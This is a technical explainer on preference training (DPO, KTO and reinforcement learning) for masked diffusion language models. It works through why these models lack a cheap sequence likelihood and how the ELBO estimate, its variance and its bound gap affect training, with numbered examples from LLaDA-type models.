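# Preference optimisation for diffusion language models: the sequence-likelihood problem and training on paired or unpaired feedback

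## How diffusion language models write text, and what preference data look like

A diffusion language model generates text by refining a whole sequence over several rounds. Most language models, including those behind the best-known chatbots, write one small piece of text at a time from left to right. Preference optimisation is a late stage of training in which developers use judgements about a model's answers, such as "this one is better than that one", to steer what it writes. The standard methods were developed for left-to-right models and rely on the probability of a complete response, which can be obtained from those models with almost no extra computation. Diffusion language models have no efficient way to compute this probability. Researchers therefore use an estimate, and much of the work on aligning these models deals with the errors that the estimate introduces.

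### Left to right, or by unmasking

Both kinds of model work with tokens, the units that software splits text into before a network processes it. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary typically contains 100,000 or more. An autoregressive model writes from left to right. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. A 500-token response therefore takes 500 passes through the network, and the model never changes a token once it has been added.

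Diffusion comes from image generation, where a network learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. Text has no direct counterpart to a slightly noisy pixel, so the usual substitute is masking, which means replacing ordinary tokens with a special placeholder token (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*). A masked diffusion model starts from placeholders and fills them in. Nearly all the research on preference training for diffusion language models concerns this kind of model.

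Training begins with the forward process, which destroys text at random. Take the sentence "The bakery opens at seven tomorrow", and count each word as one token. The process draws a masking level t between 0 and 1, then masks each token independently with probability t. At t = 0.5 the result might be

The □ opens □ □ tomorrow

where □ stands for a mask. Another draw at the same level might mask two words, or five. At t = 1 nothing of the sentence remains.

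The network takes the damaged sentence as input and outputs, for every □ at once, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose it gives "bakery" a probability of 0.2, "at" 0.9 and "seven" 0.1. The training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these three numbers, about 4.0, divided by t, which gives about 8.0. Dividing by t compensates for there being fewer masked words when t is low. Visible words add nothing to the loss. As training lowers the loss over many sentences and random maskings, the network gets better at restoring masked words from the context on either side.

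BERT, a Google model from 2018, also learned by filling in masked words, but it masked a fixed share of each text. Varying the share from 0 to 1 makes it possible to generate text, because the network is trained on every stage from fully masked to complete. Varying the share also connects the loss to probability. The negative of the loss, averaged over random maskings, is the ELBO (evidence lower bound), a computable score that is never greater than the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text.

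Generation runs the other way, and this is the reverse process. It starts from a row of masks. At each step the network predicts every masked token, the sampler keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, and the level t falls. When t drops to a lower level s, the share of predictions that go back under a mask is s/t on average. With six tokens and three steps, the bakery sentence might emerge like this:

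| Step | Level t, before and after | Share of predictions masked again | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | 1 → 2/3 | 2/3 | □ □ opens at □ □ |
| 2 | 2/3 → 1/3 | 1/2 | The □ opens at □ tomorrow |
| 3 | 1/3 → 0 | 0 | The bakery opens at seven tomorrow |

In a chatbot, the user's prompt comes before the masked tokens and stays visible throughout generation. In this basic scheme, a token that remains unmasked after a step is never changed. Some newer samplers mask such tokens again so that the model can correct its mistakes.

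The example needed three passes for six tokens because each step fixed two of them. This parallel writing is the main commercial attraction of diffusion, but it can produce words that don't fit together. The network predicts each masked position separately, so when it fixes two tokens in the same step, neither prediction depends on the other. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been correct. With more steps, the network fixes fewer tokens at once. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps for answers of a fixed length and found that accuracy on mathematics and programming problems rose as the number of steps approached the number of tokens.

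### Which tokens come first

The reverse process leaves open which predictions to keep. In principle, the sampler should choose them at random, because the forward process masks tokens at random. Most samplers instead keep the predictions to which the network assigns the highest probability and mask the rest again. A third approach is to split the response into blocks and complete them from left to right, unmasking tokens in any order within each block.

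The choice can matter a great deal. Nie and colleagues compared the three on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, using 512-token answers written in 256 steps. They tested their model before instruction training (base) and after it (instruct).

| Order of decoding | Base model, % correct | Instruct model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Highest confidence first | 64.7 | 12.9 |
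| Highest confidence first, in blocks of 32 tokens | 64.4 | 73.8 |

The collapse to 12.9% happened because the team padded short answers with end-of-text tokens during instruction training, so the model learned to predict these tokens with high confidence. A sampler that fixes the most confident predictions first then fills the answer with end-of-text tokens. Generating in blocks prevents this because the sampler has to complete the beginning of the answer before it starts on the end.

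Block decoding does not always save computation. *Reviser* (2026) points out that in the sampler released with this model, the network still processes the whole sequence at every step, and the blocks determine only which positions the sampler may unmask. Later models are trained with blocks and can store and reuse the computation for finished blocks. The number of tokens unmasked per step can also vary. A common rule accepts every prediction above a confidence threshold, or a fixed number of the most probable predictions if too few pass.

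A finished response does not show the order in which its tokens appeared, and a model could have produced the same text in a vast number of orders.

### LLaDA 8B and the models of 2026

The model in that comparison is LLaDA 8B, released in 2025 by researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group. It has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The researchers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens of text and then on 4.5 million instruction pairs, each a prompt with one reference response. Its base version roughly matched LLaMA3 8B, Meta's autoregressive model of the same size. LLaDA scored 65.9 against 65.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and was well ahead on GSM8K but behind on several tests of reasoning and common sense. The weights are public, and Kuleshov and colleagues call LLaDA the "default target" for research on later stages of training.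 Most preference experiments on diffusion language models start from its instruct version.

LLaDA 8B is now old and small. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, reached 100 billion parameters by converting an existing autoregressive model instead of training one from scratch. They treated left-to-right writing as block diffusion with blocks of one token. They enlarged the blocks in stages to 4,096 tokens, trained at that size, and then shrank them to about 32 for speed. Over 47 benchmarks the model averaged 73.18, against 73.60 for Qwen3-30B, a strong autoregressive model from Alibaba, and 72.15 for Ling-flash-2.0, an autoregressive model built from the same base model. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, added token editing to speed up generation.

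Companies also promote their diffusion models for speed. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model of 25.2 billion parameters, also converted from an autoregressive model. It writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes and produces about 1,500 tokens a second on a single chip, but its quality is somewhat lower than that of the original autoregressive model. It also starts from random tokens instead of masks, so results for masked models do not automatically apply to it. In October 2026, Inception released Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times larger than the company's first model and generates 1,068 tokens a second, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inception's Mercury 3* that, on the company's own benchmarks, the model beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of tests while running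 four to eight times faster.

Those two rivals are their makers' fast models, not their strongest. No one has yet trained a diffusion language model with the parameters, data and computing power used for the best autoregressive systems. The computing power required was long one reason to doubt diffusion. An early study found that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much as autoregressive training to fit text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) have since lowered that figure substantially in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They also cite two studies in which masked diffusion eventually overtakes the autoregressive approach when both train repeatedly on the same limited stock of text.

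### From reference answers to preferences

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. Fine-tuning for LLaDA 8B used the same loss as pretraining, except that the forward process masked only the response and left the prompt visible.

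This kind of fine-tuning gives the model one acceptable answer per prompt and no example of a bad one. The loss measures how well the network restores the exact words of the reference, so it cannot distinguish a false statement from a harmless change of wording. Preference training adds information about which answers are better or worse. It comes after fine-tuning because judgements are of little use until the model can produce answers worth judging.

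There is some evidence that skipping this stage has hurt diffusion language models. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a new masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Its base version averaged 63.9 on a set of benchmarks, slightly above the 63.3 of the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, it averaged 67.1 on a related set, compared with 77.1 for the instruct version of Qwen2.5. The team attributes most of this gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received after fine-tuning and their own model did not. This is plausible, but the two models also learned from different instruction data, and reinforcement learning for a model like Qwen covers more than human preferences, so the comparison cannot show how much of the ten-point gap preference training alone would close.

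Preference data come in two kinds. The records below are invented, but they have the form that training programs use.

| Kind of data | Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | About ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. | Preferred |
| Paired | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | Eggs are rich in protein and people cook them in many ways. | Rejected |
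| Unpaired | Write a one-line reminder about Friday's meeting. | Reminder: we meet on Friday at 10 in the small conference room. | Desirable |

Paired data consist of two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better; the first two rows together make one example. A developer typically has a model answer each prompt twice and asks hired annotators to rank the two answers, though sometimes another model ranks them. The ranking is relative, so both answers may be good or both poor. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA 8B on 350,000 pairs, and the LLaDA2.0 team assembled 1.5 million, covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Both used forms of DPO (Direct Preference Optimisation), a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model.

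Unpaired data consist of single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. The familiar source is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's answer. A user who clicks one is rating that answer alone, perhaps against what they expected. Such labels accumulate while people use a product, so they cost far less than collecting rankings, but the developer does not control which answers get a label or how many labels of each kind arrive. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation) is the best-known method for learning from them.

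A developer can always turn paired data into unpaired data by splitting each pair and labelling the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. This discards the link between the two responses, and may label a response undesirable when it was only second best. Unpaired data can seldom be turned into pairs, because each pair needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt, and users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings rarely enter the same prompt.

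## What the sequence log-likelihood does in preference training

Preference training uses judgements about complete responses to change a model's probabilities. The standard methods do this through the sequence log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole response. The derivation of DPO shows why they need this quantity. Below, x is a prompt, y is a response, π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives to y given x, and all logarithms are natural.

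### A model of choice

DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of choices between two options. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

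The letters w and l stand for the winning and losing response. The formula gives a probability of 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the winning response's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each reward with random noise added and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, this gives exactly the formula above.

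Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change the predicted choices, because they depend only on differences in reward. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

The model also assumes that preferences never form a cycle, an assumption that can fail when developers pool labels from many people. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three annotators and three answers, A, B and C. Each annotator ranks the answers consistently, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of rewards can reproduce the pooled preferences.

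### Reward minus drift

In the older two-stage procedure, developers first fit a reward model to the pairs, choosing its parameters so that the formula above gives high probability to the choices annotators actually made. They then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely produces. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this penalty in early work on language models to keep the policy from moving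 too far from its starting point. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's responses become less like that set.

This objective has an exact solution, which takes three steps to find. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over every possible response:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Since r(x, y) equals β log exp(r(x, y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

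J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The expression in the inner brackets is the reference probability, scaled up for responses with a high reward. These scaled values do not sum to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

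The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximises the objective.

A prompt with only three possible responses makes the formula concrete. Let β be 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | log(π_opt / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
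| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.462 | −0.416 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.359 | 0.584 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.179 | 0.584 |

Here Z is 1.515. B and C have the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps B twice as likely as C, as in the reference model. A remains the most likely response despite its lower reward. With β at 0.5, A's probability would fall to 0.24 and B's would rise to 0.51.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model because it is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible responses of 500 tokens.

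### How DPO removes the impossible sum

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns the solution round. Instead of starting from a reward and looking for the best policy, it starts from a policy and asks which reward would make that policy the best one. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_opt and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Adding log Z (0.416) to the last column of the table confirms this, giving the rewards 0, 1 and 1. The unknown term, β log Z(x), is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. In the table, B's log ratio exceeds A's by exactly 1, which is the difference in their rewards.

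DPO then puts the trainable policy in the place of π_opt and fits it directly to the annotators' choices. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The quantity inside σ is the preference score. Training needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate any text. Other methods for paired data keep this score but apply a different function to it. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang et al., 2024) writes several of them in one common form. With z as the score, DPO uses log(1 + exp(−z)), SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), and IPO uses (z − 1)². All of these methods need the same log-likelihoods, so switching between them does not help a model that cannot provide them.

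The cancellation works only because both responses answer the same prompt. If the preferred and rejected responses belonged to different prompts, the difference between two unknown values of log Z would remain. With a single response there is nothing to subtract, so B's reward of 1 cannot be worked out from its log ratio of 0.584 alone. Richemond and colleagues therefore train a second function alongside the policy to predict β log Z(x) for each prompt. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) criticises this joint training as unstable and replaces the learned function with a normalisation over the rewards in the data. KTO, which scores single responses by the same log ratio, uses a reference point instead.

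### One pair in numbers

Of the two answers about boiling an egg, the preferred one gives a time and the rejected one is about protein. Suppose the models give them the following log-likelihoods, with β set to 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Difference | Difference × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −38 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −32 | −3 | −0.3 |

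The preference score is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or 0.474. Both models assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one, but the DPO loss depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model on each response. Here the policy has made the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended.

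The gradient, which determines how training changes the network's parameters, is

−β × σ(−score) × [gradient of log π(y_w | x) − gradient of log π(y_l | x)]

A training step therefore raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−0.5) = 0.378 multiplied by β. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a score of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. A pair with a score of −2, which the policy ranks badly wrong, has a weight of 0.88. A pair with a score of 5 has a weight below 0.01 and almost no further effect on training.

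The log-likelihoods are between −32 and −40, but the score comes from differences of only 2 and 3, so even a modest error in one of them can change the score substantially. An error of 5 in any one of the four log-likelihoods would shift the score by 0.5, enough to double it or reduce it to zero.

### Why autoregressive models make this cheap

An autoregressive model gets its log-likelihoods from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole response is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

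log π(y | x) = log π(y_1 | x) + log π(y_2 | x, y_1) + log π(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) + …

Suppose a model gives the six words of "The bakery opens at seven tomorrow" probabilities of 0.3, 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, each given the words before it. The exact sequence log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms, −13.4.

Each term in the sum is the log of a next-token probability, which the network already computes when generating text. Generation takes one forward pass per token, but when the response already exists, the network can compute every term in a single pass, using a causal mask to keep each position from using later tokens. For each of the two responses, DPO needs one pass through the policy and one through the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its values once and store them.

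Scoring a sequence takes one pass and gives a result with no sampling error, but the compute is not negligible. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scoring 128 sequences of 32,000 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^17 arithmetic operations.

### Reward, gradient and drift

The log-likelihood has three separate uses in this training, and a substitute for it could be adequate for one and poor for another.

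Preference training uses the sequence log-likelihood to compute an implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), which replaces the score that a reward model would have given. Because the reward depends on a ratio, some estimation errors cancel. If the log-likelihood estimates for the policy and the reference model were too low by the same amount, the log-ratio would still be correct. If the log-ratios of both responses had the same error, it would cancel when the loss compares them.

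Training also uses the gradient of the sequence log-likelihood to update the model. For this purpose, only the slope matters, which is how the log-likelihood changes when a parameter changes. An estimate that was always too low by 10 would have the right slope. The slope could be wrong even if the estimate was close to the true value, and training would then move the parameters in a direction that did not make the preferred response more likely.

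Finally, the sequence log-likelihood measures how far the policy drifts from the reference model, because the KL divergence is the log ratio of their likelihoods averaged over the policy's own responses. In an autoregressive model, the chain rule splits this divergence into one contribution per token. DPO never draws responses from the policy, so it measures drift only on the responses in its data. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each and a third response zero, and the data contain a single preference, for the first over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the policy gives the second response zero probability and the first some probability, so the rest can go to the third, which is not in the data. The original objective rules this out, because giving any probability to the third response makes the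 KL divergence infinite.

So DPO and the two-stage procedure are not equivalent in practice, even though DPO is derived from that procedure. In a comparison that Zeng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 judged answers from models trained with DPO and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. It rated PPO's answers better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. The comparison used only one dataset and one automatic judge, but it gives developers a reason to consider reinforcement learning.

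### Reinforcement learning needs the likelihood too

Reinforcement learning with a reward model also has this problem. The policy generates responses, and the reward model, a separate network, scores them using only the finished text. Training then makes the better responses more likely, which requires the policy's probabilities.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which reuses each batch of responses for several updates. After the first update, the current policy differs from the one that wrote the responses, so PPO computes the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. PPO uses this ratio to correct for the mismatch and to limit the size of the update. If training raises a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.26, the ratio is 1.3. With a limit of 0.2 on either side of 1, raising the ratio above 1.2 does not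 increase the objective any further.

PPO also trains a value network to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. It keeps PPO's probability ratios, and in its standard form it adds the KL penalty to the loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The ratios and the KL penalty stay the same if an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model, as is common for mathematics and code.

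Some methods do not use the ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio's two functions separately by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO. Removing the correction for mismatch made almost no difference, but removing the limit on updates made training unstable. They then built a method that never computes the old policy's likelihoods, which matched GRPO's performance and cut training time by about 18%. To limit updates, it discards responses whose average log-likelihood per token under the current policy is above a threshold. It still trains on the gradient of the current policy's log-likelihood, as does REINFORCE, the simplest method of this family, which multiplies that gradient by the reward.

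Switching from DPO to reinforcement learning does not remove the obstacle for diffusion language models. GRPO needs the probability of each token given the tokens to its left, and *SLIM-RL* (2026) points out that a masked diffusion model has no closed form for this, because it predicts masked positions from whatever text is visible. *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) adds that the KL penalty has the same problem. The three adaptations of GRPO that *DACA-GRPO* (2026) builds on all have to estimate the log-likelihood of each response. According to *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026), wd1 drops the unstable likelihood ratios but still trains on a weighted log-likelihood. If a method keeps a ratio for the whole response, errors grow quickly, because the ratio is the exponential of a difference between two log-likelihoods. An error of 5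 in that difference would move the preference score in the egg example by 0.5, but it changes the ratio by a factor of about 150.

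## Why a diffusion language model has no cheap sequence likelihood

A masked diffusion model can generate the same response by unmasking its tokens in many different orders, and the response can have a different probability under each order. Its overall probability is the average over all orders. Any text longer than a few words has too many orders to compute this average exactly, so researchers use the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead, which they can estimate from random maskings.

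### One response, many orders

Suppose the sampler reveals one token at a time and chooses each position at random. The reverse process works this way when its steps are small enough. A response of L tokens then has L! possible orders (L × (L − 1) × … × 1), each equally likely. Let π_o(y | x) be the product of the token probabilities along one order o. The probability of the response is

π(y | x) = (1/L!) × Σ π_o(y | x), summed over all L! orders

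The six words of "The bakery opens at seven tomorrow" can be generated one at a time in 720 orders, and a 500-token response in about 10^1134. Different orders pass through the same partly masked texts, so a program could share work between them. It would still need one pass through the network for each set of visible tokens that leaves at least one token masked, which is 63 passes for the bakery sentence and about 3 × 10^150 for 500 tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, describe the problem as having to marginalise, or sum, over all the ways of generating the text.

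A response of two tokens is short enough to work out in full. Call them a, in the first position, and b, in the second, and suppose the network makes these predictions:

| Visible tokens | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | a in the first position | 0.5 |
| None | b in the second position | 0.4 |
| a | b in the second position | 0.8 |
| b | a in the first position | 0.25 |

Revealing a and then b has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Revealing b and then a has probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. A sampler that picks the order at random produces the response with probability 0.25, so the sequence log-likelihood is log 0.25, or −1.386.

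If the four predictions came from a single joint distribution, the two products would be equal, because both would be the probability of a and b together. But the network learns to make each prediction from whatever tokens are visible, and its training does not force the predictions to be consistent with one another. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, count L × 2^(L−1) ways to predict one token in a text of L tokens from some of the others. The bakery sentence has 192, of which an autoregressive model uses six. They note that different prediction orders generally give inconsistent probabilities.

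Even a single order takes many passes to score. An autoregressive model can score a whole response in one pass because it has a causal mask. LLaDA has no such mask, so every position uses all the visible tokens on both sides, and each pass gives predictions for only one set of visible tokens. In the example, a fully masked input gives the values 0.5 and 0.4, but finding the 0.8 takes a second pass with *a* visible. Scoring a 500-token response in one order, one token at a time, takes 500 passes.

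### From the log of an average to an average of logs

The ELBO takes the logarithm of each order's probability first and averages afterwards:

log π(y | x) = log[(1/L!) × Σ π_o(y | x)] ≥ (1/L!) × Σ log π_o(y | x) = ELBO

The middle step follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. The likelihood is the arithmetic mean of the orders' probabilities, and the exponential of the ELBO is their geometric mean, which is never larger.

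For the two tokens, the ELBO is (log 0.40 + log 0.10)/2 = (−0.916 − 2.303)/2 = −1.609, which corresponds to a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.25. The bound gap is the sequence log-likelihood minus the ELBO, or −1.386 − (−1.609) = 0.223.

Moving the logarithm inside the average makes the calculation manageable. The log of a product is a sum, so each order contributes a sum of single-token log-probabilities, and the ELBO is the average of these sums. A program can estimate that average from a random sample of orders without going through every one.

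### Two ways to draw a masking

The sample does not have to follow an order from start to finish. Stop a random order at a random step, when l tokens are still masked. Each of the l tokens is equally likely to come next, and one pass gives the log-probability of all of them, so the program can average over the l tokens instead of picking one. The order has L steps, so the program multiplies this average by L. The result is the fixed-count form of the ELBO:

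ELBO = average of (L/l) × Σ log π(y_i | x, visible tokens), summed over the masked positions i

Here l is a random whole number from 1 to L, and the l masked positions are a random choice from the response.

The masking-level form is the training loss with its sign reversed:

ELBO = average of (1/t) × Σ log π(y_i | x, visible tokens), summed over the masked positions i

Here t is the random masking level of the forward process. Ou and colleagues prove that the two forms have the same average. The chance of masking one particular set of l tokens is t^l × (1 − t)^(L−l). Dividing this by t and averaging over all levels gives (l − 1)! × (L − l)!/L!, which is also that set's total weight in the fixed-count form.

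Single draws scatter more widely around the average in the masking-level form than in the fixed-count form. At t = 0.5, the forward process masks three of the six words in the bakery sentence on average, but it may mask one or five. The masking-level form multiplies by 2 in either case, so it counts the equivalent of two words in one draw and ten in the other, although the sentence always has six. The fixed-count form multiplies by 6 when one word is masked and by 1.2 when five are, so every draw counts the equivalent of six words. The difference grows at low masking levels. At t = 0.01, most draws mask nothing and return zero, but an occasional draw masks one word and multiplies its log-probability by 100. If t can come arbitrarily close to 0, these rare large values make the variance of the masking-level form infinite.

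In tests of LLaDA, Nie and colleagues needed more than 1,000 draws for stable results with the masking-level form but only 128 with the fixed-count form. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which adapts KTO to diffusion models, also estimates log-likelihoods with the fixed-count form.

Draws in the fixed-count form still vary, because some tokens are harder to predict than others and some visible tokens are more helpful than others. The two-token response has three possible draws:

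| Masked tokens | Visible tokens | Calculation | Estimate | Chance of this draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | None | log 0.5 + log 0.4 | −1.609 | 1/2 |
| b | a | 2 × log 0.8 | −0.446 | 1/4 |
| a | b | 2 × log 0.25 | −2.773 | 1/4 |

The average, weighted by these chances, is −1.609, the ELBO. (The draw with both tokens masked equals the ELBO only because 0.8 × 0.25 happens to equal 0.5 × 0.4.) The ELBO is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood of −1.386, but an estimate from a few draws may exceed that value, as the single draw of −0.446 does.

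Taking more draws brings the estimate closer to the bound, −1.609, but does not close the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood, −1.386. This gap is a separate error from estimation noise, and VRPO, the best-known adaptation of DPO to these models, reduces only the noise.

### How large the bound gap is

The gap is zero only if every order gives the response the same probability. This is always true of a one-token response, which has only one order. For longer responses, the gap is roughly half the variance of the log-probabilities across orders when they vary moderately, so doubling their spread makes the gap about four times as large. In the two-token example, the two log-probabilities lie 0.693 on either side of their average. Half their variance of 0.48 is 0.24, close to the true gap of 0.223.

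A perfectly trained network would reproduce the conditional probabilities of the distribution that the training text came from. Every order would then give a sequence the same probability, and the gap would vanish. How close real networks come to this is in dispute. Zhu and colleagues, who trained LLaDA with VRPO, cite earlier work that considers the ELBO's bias "negligible" in a well-trained model when the diffusion steps are very small. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) calls the ELBO a "tight and practically effective surrogate", citing results in evaluation and preference training. However, small steps only ensure that the sampler reveals tokens one at a time, and different orders can still give different probabilities.

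In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) call the bound loose. They compared the ELBO with the exact likelihood under a fixed order, using a published set of masked diffusion models with up to about 1 billion parameters and the same held-out texts for both measures. They could not measure the bound gap itself, because that would require the likelihood over all random orders. At the largest training budget, the best models' average negative log-likelihood per token was 2.897 according to the ELBO and 2.825 according to the exact likelihood with left-to-right unmasking.

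A difference of 0.07 per token is only 2.5% of the total, but over 500 tokens it comes to 36, while the preference score for the two answers about boiling an egg came from differences of 2 and 3. The small percentage and the large sum may explain why some researchers find the ELBO tight and others find it loose. Part of the 0.07 may arise because left-to-right is an easier order than a random one, so the figure is not a measurement of the bound gap. In training, only the difference between the policy's gap and the reference model's gap matters, because any part they share cancels.

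Another result from *DUEL* fits the idea that disagreement between orders causes the gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood. Turok and colleagues scored three small models, each trained with a different block size. The exact log-likelihood exceeded the ELBO by about 0.05 per token for blocks of 4 tokens, 0.06 for blocks of 8 and 0.07 for blocks of 16. Larger blocks allow more orders, while blocks of one token would allow only one order and so leave no gap. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and in this test too the exact scores used a different order from the ELBO.

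The choice of measure also affects the finding that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computing power as autoregressive training. That figure came from comparing exact likelihoods for autoregressive models with ELBOs for diffusion models. When Turok and colleagues repeated the comparison with exact likelihoods for both kinds of model, the factor fell to about 9.

### The likelihood depends on the decoder

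Even with no bound gap, the ELBO would describe a way of writing that hardly anyone uses. It bounds the likelihood of a response when the sampler unmasks positions in random order. Turok and colleagues know of no large masked diffusion model whose developers report their main results with random unmasking. Developers use fixed rules instead, such as highest confidence first. Changing the rule changes the probability of each response, even though the network stays the same. For the two tokens:

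| How the sampler unmasks | Probability of the response | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in random order | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| a first | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| b first | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| Both in the same step | 0.20 | −1.609 |

In the last row, the sampler draws each token without conditioning on the other, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.4. Some reinforcement learning methods score a whole response this way because it takes only one pass. Kuleshov and colleagues call this a mean-field approximation, meaning it treats the tokens as independent.

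A sampler that starts with the most confident prediction could match either of the middle rows. It compares the highest probability that the network gives any token at each position, whether or not that token is the one in the response. Suppose a is the most probable token in the first position, at 0.5. If the network gives another token c a probability of 0.49 in the second position, the sampler starts with the first position and the response has a probability of 0.40. If c's probability is 0.51 instead, the sampler starts with the second position and the response has a probability of 0.10.

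The ELBO is not a lower bound for every decoder. In the table, the log-likelihood with b first is −2.303, well below the ELBO of −1.609. The same happens with real models. Turok and colleagues computed exact likelihoods for a 110-million-parameter model on 1,000 texts, using several unmasking rules. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 22 means the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing evenly among 22 tokens.

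| Unmasking rule | 1 token per pass | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 21.46 | 44.51 | 109.00 | 240.27 |
| Highest confidence first | 22.04 | 34.74 | 67.15 | 165.48 |
| Largest lead over the second-best token first | 22.35 | 32.33 | 57.66 | 141.31 |

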